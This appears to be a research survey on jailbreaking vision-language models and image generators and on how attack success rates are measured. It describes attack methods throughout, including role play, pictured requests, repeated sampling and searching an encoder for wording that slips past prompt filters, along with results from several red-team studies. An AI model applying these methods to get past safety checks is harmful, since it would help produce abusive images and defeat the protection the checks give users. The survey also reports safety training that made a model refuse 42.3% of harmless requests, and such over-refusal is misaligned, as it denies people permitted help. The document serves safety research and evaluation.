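Developers train a model to do what users ask but to refuse some requests. Some jailbreaks leave the prohibited request in plain text and add a reason to comply. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds, including role play, fictional settings, restrictions on the form of the answer and claims of special authority. In the earlier example, the homework tutor gives the pupil an answer inside a poem because writing poems on request is also part of its job.

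If this explanation is right, added pressure should weaken refusals even in typed English, which safety training presumably covers best. One piece of evidence is that an agreeable opening affects the rest of a reply, an effect GCG exploits. Derner and Batistič's jailbreak prompt provides another test, because it tells the model to set aside its restrictions but leaves the request unchanged.

On typed text, the jailbreak prompt raised the average success rate from 5% to 12% on Llama 4 Scout, from 3% to 8% on Qwen2-VL, and only from 1% to 2% on GPT-4.1-mini. In English alone, the rate on Llama rose from 11% to 21%. With pictures, the prompt lowered the success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 16% to 12%, and the model refused more often in all seven languages. Derner and Batistič suggest that the prompt may sometimes trigger the model's safety training. That seems likely, because the prompt is one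 of the best-known jailbreaks and developers have had plenty of time to train against it.

These results also help to separate two explanations, gaps in training and competing objectives. A plain picture of the request adds no new reason to comply, yet it was far more effective against GPT-4.1-mini than the jailbreak prompt, so a gap in training is the better explanation for that model. Both seem to matter for Llama 4 Scout, where the picture and the prompt together worked better than either alone. The test probably understates the effect of jailbreak prompts, since it used one old prompt, and newer ones may not be in the safety data. On the other hand, the researchers put the prompt in the system message, which carries more authority than a user's message and can't be written by users of an ordinary chat app.

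Adding a picture can also make a model less likely to refuse. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful typed requests on their own but 76.9% when a related harmful picture came with them. In about half of the cases that changed from refusal to compliance, the model referred to the picture before answering, as if the request had become one to discuss the image. A blank picture lowered the refusal rate by 5.5 points, so the picture's content cannot explain the whole 13.8-point drop.

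Training a model to be safer can also make it less helpful. Lee, Shu and Xiong compared their 1,400 examples with Pragma-VL, a much larger training method that uses reinforcement learning. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pragma-VL raised the rate of safe replies on SIUO to 61.1%, but the model then refused 42.3% of harmless requests, up from 0.2%. With the smaller set, 69.5% of replies were safe and the model refused only 7.0% of harmless requests. That set paired every harmful question with a harmless one about the same photograph, which may have taught the model to make finer distinctions. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore depends heavily on the training examples.

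### Does stronger reasoning help?

Recognising harm that arises only from a combination of inputs seems to require reasoning, because a model has to work out what would happen if someone followed its advice. A model that reasons before answering ought to be better at this. But the same reasoning can also help it reassemble a request that was split into parts, or find an innocent reading that justifies an answer.

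The closest thing to a controlled test is Li and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen3.5-9B models, one of which writes out its reasoning before it replies. The ordinary version refused 99.6% of typed harmful requests and the thinking version 98.5%. When the request was written in a picture and accompanied by a neutral question, the ordinary version refused 100.0% of the time and the thinking version 93.9%. When the harm was only in the scene, the rates were 93.4% and 50.8%. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the lowest refusal rate of the ten models on these scenes, at 10.4%, but it also refused typed requests least often and comes from a different developer.

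Greater size had a different effect. With 2 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL refused 56.3% of the harmful scenes, compared with 89.2% at 8 billion and 88.7% at 32 billion. Weak reasoning in general is therefore a poor explanation for the thinking model's result.

One pair of models is limited evidence, and the judge recorded only whether each reply was a refusal. A thinking model that described a safe version of the pictured activity, or answered with sensible warnings, would have counted as complying. Some of the drop in refusals from 93.4% to 50.8% could therefore reflect better judgement about vague requests. Separating that from real failures would require scoring how harmful the answers were.

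## Can image and video generators be manipulated through their prompts?

Jailbreaking an image or video generator produces a prohibited picture or clip, rather than the prohibited text that a jailbroken vision-language model produces. The developer can inspect the picture or clip before the user sees it, so the attacker needs a prompt that gets past every check and still leads to the prohibited content.

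### From a prompt to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a second network starts from random noise and gradually removes the noise, guided by those vectors, until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable image on one attempt and a prohibited one on the next.

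An older diffusion model can't refuse a prompt and draws something even for a meaningless one. Some newer systems put a language model in front of the image generator. In the thinking mode that came with ChatGPT Images 2.0, a language model reasons about the request, can search the web and works out what the picture should contain, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Toback's *A New Top Banana* (2026) contrasts this with generators that start drawing immediately. A model that plans first can decline the request or plan a harmless version of it.

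### Where a generator can block a request

Suppose a website for people with a phobia of cats offers an image generator and prohibits pictures of cats. The operator can enforce the ban by checking the prompt, changing the generator or checking the finished picture.

A prompt filter meant to block images of cats will stop "a cat on a sofa", but it will probably allow "a furry pet asleep on a sofa", and the generator may still draw a cat. A filter strict enough to block the second prompt would also block people who used it to request a picture of a dog.

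The operator can change the generator by removing cats from the training data or by training the finished model not to draw them, which researchers call concept erasure. Data filters miss some pictures, and erasure may stop the word "cat" from producing the image while other words still produce it. Legislators and others have proposed removing pictures of children from training data to prevent generators from producing child sexual abuse material. However, Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that a team led by Ana-Maria Cretu found this gives only limited protection.

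A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on how the prompt was worded, but it may miss partly hidden objects, such as a cat half behind a curtain. It also can't establish facts outside the picture, such as whether the person shown agreed to be depicted.

OpenAI uses all three kinds of protection and has measured how often its two checks fail. It ran 3,112 prompts written to produce prohibited images and repeated them in thinking mode to collect more violations. An AI grader decided by consensus over ten judgements which images broke the rules.

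| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Prohibited images missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In instant mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the prohibited images and the image check missed 12.7%. If the two failed independently, 2.9% of the images (0.228 × 0.127) would get past both. In fact 3.9% did, so the checks mostly miss different images, and using both is worthwhile.

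Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited images, which OpenAI attributes to training the model to turn such requests into safe ones. But the filters caught a smaller share of those that remained, probably because the model had already avoided the obvious cases. Prohibited images got through at almost the same rate in both modes, so on this test thinking mode prevented some images that the filters would otherwise have blocked, but it didn't make the whole system noticeably safer.

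These rates may be too low, because an image that fooled both the grader and the checks wouldn't count as a violation.

OpenAI has since replaced the model. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (Willison, 2026) dates the new model's release to 8 September 2026 and describes two variants, Sunburst for precise editing and Flare for speed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, Sunburst showed prohibited images 1.09% of the time, Flare 1.41% and the older Images 2.0 1.64%. None of the differences is statistically significant.

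A failure of the checks would matter much more for sexual content than for political content. For political prompts, Sunburst produced a safe image 90.4% of the time and the checks blocked 9.2%. For sexual prompts, it produced a safe image only 10.4% of the time and the checks blocked 89.1%.

### Searching with the text encoder

An older diffusion model receives the prompt only through its text encoder. If two prompts give the same vectors, they lead to the same picture from the same starting noise, however different they look to a person. Someone with white-box access to the encoder can therefore search for permitted wording with an internal representation like that of a blocked prompt. In general form, the search is

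maximise cos(E(p), E(b)), subject to p passing the prompt check

where b is the blocked prompt, p is the candidate and E is the encoder's output, treated here as one vector. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose "a cat on a sofa" is represented by the two-number vector (3, 4). A candidate at (4, 3) scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) scores 0, so the program would keep the first. Like GCG, the program has to swap whole tokens. But it needs only the encoder, which is much smaller than the whole generator, so it doesn't have to generate an image at each step.

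A candidate with a high score may still fail, for example by getting past the prompt check but producing a picture of a sofa with no cat. *GenBreak* describes a trade-off in earlier attacks, where the prompts that produced the most harmful images were also easy for filters to detect. *AutoPrompt* (2025, unrelated to the older text search of the same name) adds that methods needing white-box access tend to produce meaningless strings that filters easily block.

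The encoders in current commercial systems are secret, so an attacker has to find a prompt using an open encoder and hope that it also works on the secret one. If a language model rewrites the request before the system generates an image, it would probably also remove the exact tokens that the search found. Even if the prompt still worked, the resulting image would have to pass the image check.

There is little direct evidence on how well these searches work today, but other early methods have done badly. SneakyPrompt, published in 2023, uses a black-box search to reword blocked prompts. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reran it along with two later rewording methods. All three came within a few percentage points of their published results on the open generators used in the original papers, but none produced an image on OpenAI's DALL·E 3 that a person confirmed as a violation.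 The study did not include searches that use an encoder's gradients.

### What counts as a prohibited picture?

Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle, an AI security company, examined the judges used in earlier studies before testing any attack, because an attack optimised against a poor judge can score well without succeeding.

Members of the team labelled about 1,300 images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as successes. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, but only 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, hate, self-injury and suicide. Judgements in these latter categories depend heavily on context, such as whether a red liquid looks like blood.

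The automatic judges disagreed even more with people. When checking DALL·E 3 images for nudity, the widely used detector NudeNet found 8% of the violations that people had confirmed. InternVL2, a vision-language model, found 79%, but only 35% of the images it flagged were real violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with strict written criteria, finding 70%, and 67% of the images it flagged were real violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues used Gemini to guide their search and relied on people to confirm the main results.

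The measured success of older attacks depended heavily on the choice of judge. The developers of one method, RPG-RT, had reported a 31.33% success rate on DALL·E 3. When White Circle reran it, the attack succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts with NudeNet as the judge, but produced only 3 prohibited images in 990 attempts with Gemini as the judge. White Circle's versions of the older attacks were best-effort reproductions, and some of the original methods rely on private data, so their developers might achieve higher success rates.

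### Results on current generators

White Circle's own attack is an automated black-box search in which a language model writes prompts and uses the judge's scores to improve its general approach. The researchers allowed three attempts per prompt and counted a success if any of the three images was a violation. They tested DALL·E 3, from 2023, and two much newer generators, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at its default moderation setting.

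| Prohibited content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People confirmed the successes in the nudity row and the 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The researchers estimated the other figures by multiplying the success rate based on Gemini's flags by the share of flags that people confirmed in a sample. For violence on GPT-Image-2, for example, the rate was 38.1% and about half of the flags were correct, so the estimate is 19.1%. This corrects for false alarms but not for violations that Gemini missed.

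The nudity rates come from the final stage, when the search used only its five best approaches. During the search, the human-confirmed rates were 5.2% on DALL·E 3, 5.7% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2. An attacker who can generate a few thousand images can therefore find approaches that work more than once, but most prompts still fail.

Even among the final prompts, about 29 in 30 failed to produce nudity in three attempts on GPT-Image-2. Press coverage made the attack sound more dependable. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), which summarises Ars Technica's October report on the research, says the method works "with relative consistency".

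In White Circle's table, DALL·E 3 was the weakest of the three generators at blocking nudity. This contradicts Kern (2026), *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, which reported that newer models are said to be even more vulnerable to producing prohibited nudes. The newer generators did worse on violence and self-injury, but those comparisons are uneven because the researchers used a different model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts for these two categories.

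To test how much the filters contribute, researchers in a separate experiment put OpenAI's moderation classifier around an open generator, FLUX.2, and changed only the score at which the classifier blocked an image. Attacks trained against a lenient setting succeeded on 8.3% and 13.0% of images at that setting, but on none at a strict one. Training against the strict setting also tended to fail, because the attacks had almost no successes to learn from. The experiment didn't measure how many harmless images the strict setting would block, which is its main drawback.

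White Circle's policy is to coordinate with affected companies before publication, and it is withholding the prompts and approaches that worked. Fixes made after such findings can leave other methods working. In an earlier case, in June 2026, the British security company Mindgard told the BBC that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images. OpenAI added safeguards and said it had also fixed an earlier weakness that allowed nude deepfakes of real people, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new image made by another method, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

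In July, Mindgard found that the ChatGPT prompt also worked on SpaceXAI's model, Grok (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). The prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent images, so a check on its wording is likely to miss it.

### Does abuse require a jailbreak?

The largest documented episode of this kind involved no jailbreak. In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok's account for sexualised pictures, and it posted them. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 user requests. Of the images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing people who looked 18 or younger.

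AI Forensics blamed a lack of guardrails. Its figures show that a user could get sexualised images simply by asking. They measure clothing and apparent age, so they can't show how many of the pictures depicted real people without their consent.

AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January 2026, and took this as a sign of new safeguards on X. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the version on X. The same generator therefore had different levels of protection depending on where it was used, and a user refused on X could go to the website instead of looking for a jailbreak.

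Video generators have a similar problem. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* describes tools that lacked safeguards against making sexual videos of people without their consent. Some were free, and hobbyists had written guides to using them. Hany Farid, a synthetic media expert at UC Berkeley, told the outlet that such tools needed safeguards, such as DALL·E's checks on prompts and finished images.

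Much less is known about jailbreaks of video generators that have safeguards. White Circle tested only still images. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (2026), a study of content harmful to public health, covered ten image generators but only two video generators.

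## How is attack success measured, and how far can the rates be trusted?

Two studies of nearly the same attack can report very different success rates because they used different judges, allowed different numbers of attempts or chose different requests. For example, in White Circle's tests of DALL·E 3, an attack looked effective when scored by one judge but almost never succeeded when scored by another.

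### What counts as a success

If a pupil gets the homework tutor to reply, "Sure, the answer to question 4 is 12", when the right answer is 15, some common measures count the jailbreak as a success and others don't.

| Measure | What counts as a success | The tutor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | Any reply without a stock phrase such as "I can't help" | Success |
| Toxicity score | A reply that a classifier rates as hateful, threatening or rude | Failure |
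| A model's judgement | A reply that another model considers prohibited | Probably a success |
| Human judgement | A reply that a person considers prohibited | Depends on the person's instructions |
| Usefulness | A reply that would actually help the person asking | Failure |

Searching replies for refusal phrases is easy, but it counts nonsense and polite evasion as successes. Tan and colleagues' GCG attacks therefore looked much stronger by this measure than when GPT-4o judged the replies. Toxicity scores suit attacks meant to produce insults, but they miss dangerous instructions written in a polite tone.

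Most recent studies use a model to judge whether an attack succeeded, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies. Researchers then check the model's judgements against those of human labellers, who also need rules for what counts as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of text models, labellers assessed whether a model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful.

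Usefulness is the hardest to measure, because judging it takes expertise and nobody wants to test dangerous instructions by following them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which a large share of supposed jailbreaks had produced answers that were invented or useless in practice. The judges in that work had responded more to malicious wording than to real harmful knowledge.

### How much do judges disagree?

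*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran several attacks on six open vision-language models with 200 harmful requests. GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, both scored the same replies. These are the average success rates for four of the attacks.

| Attack | GPT-4 as judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Request written in a picture (FigStep) | 51.7% | 25.1% |
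| Harmful picture with text (Hades) | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| Image optimised on other models (ImgJP) | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Image optimised through queries (AttackVLM) | 42.3% | 38.1% |

The first two attacks rank above the optimised images when GPT-4 judges the responses, but below them when the classifier does. Weng and colleagues suspect that models often describe a harmful picture without answering the request, and that only GPT-4 counts such descriptions as harmful. The results for the InstructBLIP model fit this explanation. When the request was in a picture, the model merely repeated the text, and the success rate was 54% according to GPT-4 but 14% according to the classifier.

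*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels. The labelled replies came from four open text models, which the researchers attacked in several ways, including GCG. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Averaging their scores didn't help much, and on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

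That result is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Still, success rates are based on flagged replies. In one comparison, an attack that tries huge numbers of random variations of a prompt had the highest rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed. This correction can only lower a rate, because nobody looked for successes that the fifth judge had missed.

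Some judges do much better. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 with detailed written criteria, and its harm scores agreed almost perfectly with human experts' scores (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). The success rates from GPT-5 and the experts differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The two studies don't contradict each other, because *MMJailBench* used a newer judge and its replies had not been filtered to leave mostly hard cases.

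Even a fairly accurate judge can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first model, and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second. Something similar has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of replying safely that two judges often mistook for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

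The formula also shows why low rates need the most careful checking. If the true rate is 1%, and a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate is about 5.9%, and about 85% of the successes it counts are false alarms.

### What repeated attempts do to a rate

If an attack has a chance p of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in n tries is

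1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five tries, 64% in 20 and 92% in 50. The same attack on the same model could therefore have a success rate of 5% in a paper that allows one try and 64% in a paper that allows 20.

Researchers have to measure the success rate over many tries directly. It can't be calculated from the average rate for a single try, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. An average of 5% could mean that one request in 20 always works and the rest never do, in which case 20 tries at each request still give 5%. It could also mean that half of the requests have a 10% chance on each try and the other half have none, in which case 20 tries give 44%.

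Chouldechova and colleagues found an unfair comparison of this kind in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for a new method on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 31% for GCG. The new method sampled 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

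Huang and colleagues had varied the sampling settings, which control how a model chooses each token. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes the model pick less probable tokens more often. To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made some requests less likely to work on any one try, but it gave many requests that had almost no chance of working a small chance on each try, which added up over 49 tries.

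Repeating a request can even rival a sophisticated attack. When the same researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% worked at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new attack should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

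Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of flagging at least one of 20 safe replies and a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392. Some of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request before counting a success.

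A published rate means little without the number of tries, how the researchers combined them, the sampling settings and the exact model version. Companies update or withdraw commercial models without notice, so a rate for a brand name with no version or date may describe a system that nobody can test again. In their reading of the literature, Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

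### Scoring harm, fit and detail

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 attacks and 15 defences in the same way and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with three scores. A judge rates how much harm the reply could lead to on a scale of 1 to 10, then rates how well it fits the request and how detailed it is, each on a scale of 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if all three scores are at least 3. A reply that scores 7 for harm, 4 for fit and 2 for detail would fail, though many simpler judges would count it as a success.

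Under this rule, five white-box attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded between 15.4% and 62.9% of the time. Jia and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to a lack of detail in the answers, whose average scores for detail were between 1.9 and 2.9. They can't tell whether remaining safety training kept the answers vague or the model couldn't give better ones. For an early model such as MiniGPT-4, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

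A reply's level of detail does not show whether it is harmful. Against three of the attacks, GPT-5's replies averaged more than 3.5 for detail, although fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded. Presumably many of these replies were thorough but safe.

The score for fit helps identify models that resist an attack only because they don't understand it. An attack that disguises the request so the model must decode it succeeded 54.7% of the time on Gemma-3 and 0.3% on DeepSeek-VL2. But DeepSeek-VL2's replies averaged only 1.2 out of 5 for fit, so it was mostly failing at the task. Weng and colleagues saw the same with MiniGPT-4, which sometimes mistook a request written in a picture for an instruction to draw a picture and apologised that it could only produce text.

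The ranking of defences also depends on the choice of attacks. Jia and colleagues tested 13 of the defences on GPT-4o. These two had nearly opposite results.

| Defence on GPT-4o | Attack with distracting images | Attack with a disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 56.6% |
| JailGuard, which compares replies to altered copies of the input | 3.1% | 56.1% |
| MLLM-Protector, which checks the finished reply | 14.9% | 0.3% |

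A paper that tested only one of these attacks could make either defence look excellent or nearly useless.

### Separating the parts of an attack

Most benchmarks pair each harmful request with one wording and one picture, so a high success rate doesn't show whether the wording or the picture weakened the refusal. Wang and colleagues combined 272 requests with six wordings, five kinds of picture and two ways of presenting the text (typed or written in an image), and gave the resulting 16,320 inputs to 16 models. They counted a reply as a success only if it gave help that someone could act on. Average attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 78.4% across the models.

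Attack success depended more on what a picture showed than on whether one was included. Attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time without a picture and between 35.5% and 37.0% of the time with a blank, random or unrelated one. Pictures related to the request raised the rate to between 43.2% and 47.7%, and those that made the request look officially approved raised it the most.

Writing the request in an image lowered the average rate from 50.7% to 40.6%. Misreading explains little of this drop, since the rates were 50.9% and 42.3% after the researchers excluded replies that had misunderstood the task. Derner and Batistič had found that pictures of text usually helped the attacker. The results probably differ because they compared plain requests, while Wang and colleagues used jailbreak wording in every request, including the typed ones. The gap between typed and image requests also varied by model.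 It was 50.5 percentage points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Wang and colleagues conclude that wording is the largest source of variation. On 12 of the 16 models, the most and least successful wordings were more than 40 points apart. However, on 14 of the 16, the gap between the most and least successful requests was even wider. The two gaps are not quite comparable, because the extremes naturally lie further apart among 272 requests than among six wordings, and each request had only 60 replies per model. The data show that wording matters a great deal, but not that it matters more than what the user asks for.

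One weakness is that GPT-5, which had the lowest attack success rate, judged its own replies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output when they act as judges. GPT-5's close agreement with the experts makes a large error unlikely, but that agreement was measured across all the replies, not separately for GPT-5's own.

A benchmark's size seems to matter less than its design. A reduced version of one benchmark, with 1,500 inputs, gave rates that differed from the full results by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

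### Measuring the fall under attack

A model that answers many harmful requests without any attack will have a high attack success rate even if the attack does nothing. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, deal with this by testing each model twice, first with ordinary hazardous prompts and then with the same prompts after a jailbreak technique has altered them. The work is a draft benchmark, version 0.5, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its main measure is

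resilience gap = share of safe replies to ordinary prompts − share of safe replies under attack

For 39 open text models, the average share of safe replies fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under jailbreak attack. MLCommons says that none of the 39 achieved a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. That is true of the percentages, but on the benchmark's five-step grading scale, four models kept the same grade, 29 fell by one grade and six fell by two.

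The multimodal part was much smaller, with five vision-language models and two attacks. The average share of safe replies fell from 83.3% without an attack to 58.0% under attack, although one model did better under attack. One of the two attacks always worked on one model and never on another, so replacing a single model could change the average a lot.

A gap can be small because models already gave many unsafe replies to ordinary prompts. In the text test, sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, at 6.4 points, but models gave safe replies to only 59.3% of the ordinary prompts in that category. Under attack, the rate fell to 52.9%, the lowest of any category.

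The judge is the weakest part of the text test. On a set of 921 prompts altered with the same attack techniques, it passed 17.1% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe replies as unsafe. If these error rates held throughout the attack phase, the formula above implies that about 19% of replies under attack were unsafe, roughly half the 40% that the benchmark reported. The same error rates can't have held for ordinary prompts, because the judge would then have flagged at least 29.7% of replies, and it flagged only 20.1%. The judge was probably more accurate on ordinary prompts, in which case some of the gap between the ordinary and attack rates comes from extra false alarms under attack.

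Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't yet accurate enough for a final version, but argue that it is stable enough to compare models. This argument holds only if the judge's errors are similar for all the models.

### Do published rates overstate the danger?

Many of the targets are old or small. The six models in *MMJ-Bench* date from 2023 and early 2024, and the largest model in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has 32 billion parameters. Results like these are weak evidence about the best-defended models, two of which had attack success rates below 10% in Wang and colleagues' tests. But 13 of the 16 models in the same tests, including several recent commercial ones, had rates above 30%, so the age and size of the targets don't fully explain the high rates.

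Some of the requests used to measure attack success are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 160 requests from the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how paid adult websites work. Of the ten requests about politics, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, might do so in seven and wouldn't in two. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests were counted as successes, depending on the model. The researchers used the same requests in their own repetition experiment, so the 83% they reached partly reflects how often Llama 2 answers harmless questions.

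Many success rates are also inflated because they count vague or incorrect answers as successes. Jia and colleagues' scores for detail are direct evidence of this, as are the low scores for how specific and convincing answers were in Cui and colleagues' tests of transferable images.

Another objection is that the answers may contain only what anyone could find with a search engine. That may be true for many requests, but the success rates provide no evidence either way, because none of these benchmarks compares a model's answer with publicly available information or tests whether the answer helps somebody do something they couldn't do before.

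### Or do they understate it?

The evidence is strongest that the number of tries affects measured success rates. GCG's rates more than doubled when Beyer and colleagues counted the best of 50 replies instead of one. Wang and colleagues drew only one reply to each input. Even if 100 independent tries all fail, the true success rate per try could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 tries.

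Benchmarks also average over attacks, while a real attacker can keep whichever one works. Goel and colleagues found that a few techniques had large effects on text models and one had almost none, yet all of them count equally towards the score. They say that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the score isn't an assessment of risk.

Fixed prompts are a particular problem in tests of defences. Jia and colleagues used existing attacks that had not been adapted to the defences, so their lowest success rates show only how well a defence stops such attacks. Low rates may also not last if they occur because the model failed to understand the prompt. A later version of DeepSeek-VL2 that could decode the disguised request might refuse it or comply.

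An attacker can query an open model without limit, so the success rate over many tries is the more realistic measure. For a commercial service, which rate is more realistic depends on how quickly the provider notices the attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful material often led to account suspensions.

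## How well do current commercial models resist?

Commercial models differ so much in their resistance to jailbreaks that an average across them would mean little. MLCommons's AILuminate results can't show which products are more resistant because they omit the models' names, but FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, names the models in its own results.

### The price of a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. The team combined publicly known techniques, such as role play and disguised text, into 1,500 templates that can each carry any request. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500. The requests covered five domains: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear and explosive threats. A template counted as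 a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

| Model and week of the test | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Among 500 expert templates | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (13 July) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (29 June) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (13 July) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
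| GPT-5.6 Sol (13 July) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI describes the spread in cost as more than a hundredfold. That is true of Grok 4.5, which was at least 240 times cheaper to jailbreak than the two strongest models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least 50 times cheaper. These prices understate the difference that experience made. Of the expert's templates, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random templates. A skilled attacker would therefore have needed very little searching to find one that worked.

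The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, not an estimate of what a jailbreak would cost. If 3 in every 1,000 random templates were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, a test of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out rare ones, but it shows that finding one this way would probably be expensive. All the prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

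Finding a template that worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain cost $58. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, overstates this result by saying that $58 was enough to get harmful information from the model in every domain. None of the expert's 500 templates was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. The cheapest domain was cyberattacks, at $24.

### How secure are the zeros?

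Three automatic graders based on GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content, and a reply had to pass all three to count as a success. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' results with human labels on 600 replies. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Those errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the same error rates applied to every template, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score

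0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 ≈ 0.69

and would not count as universal. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a zero doesn't by itself show that no template worked often. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the companies with the zeros, rarely produced any harmful replies in preliminary runs.

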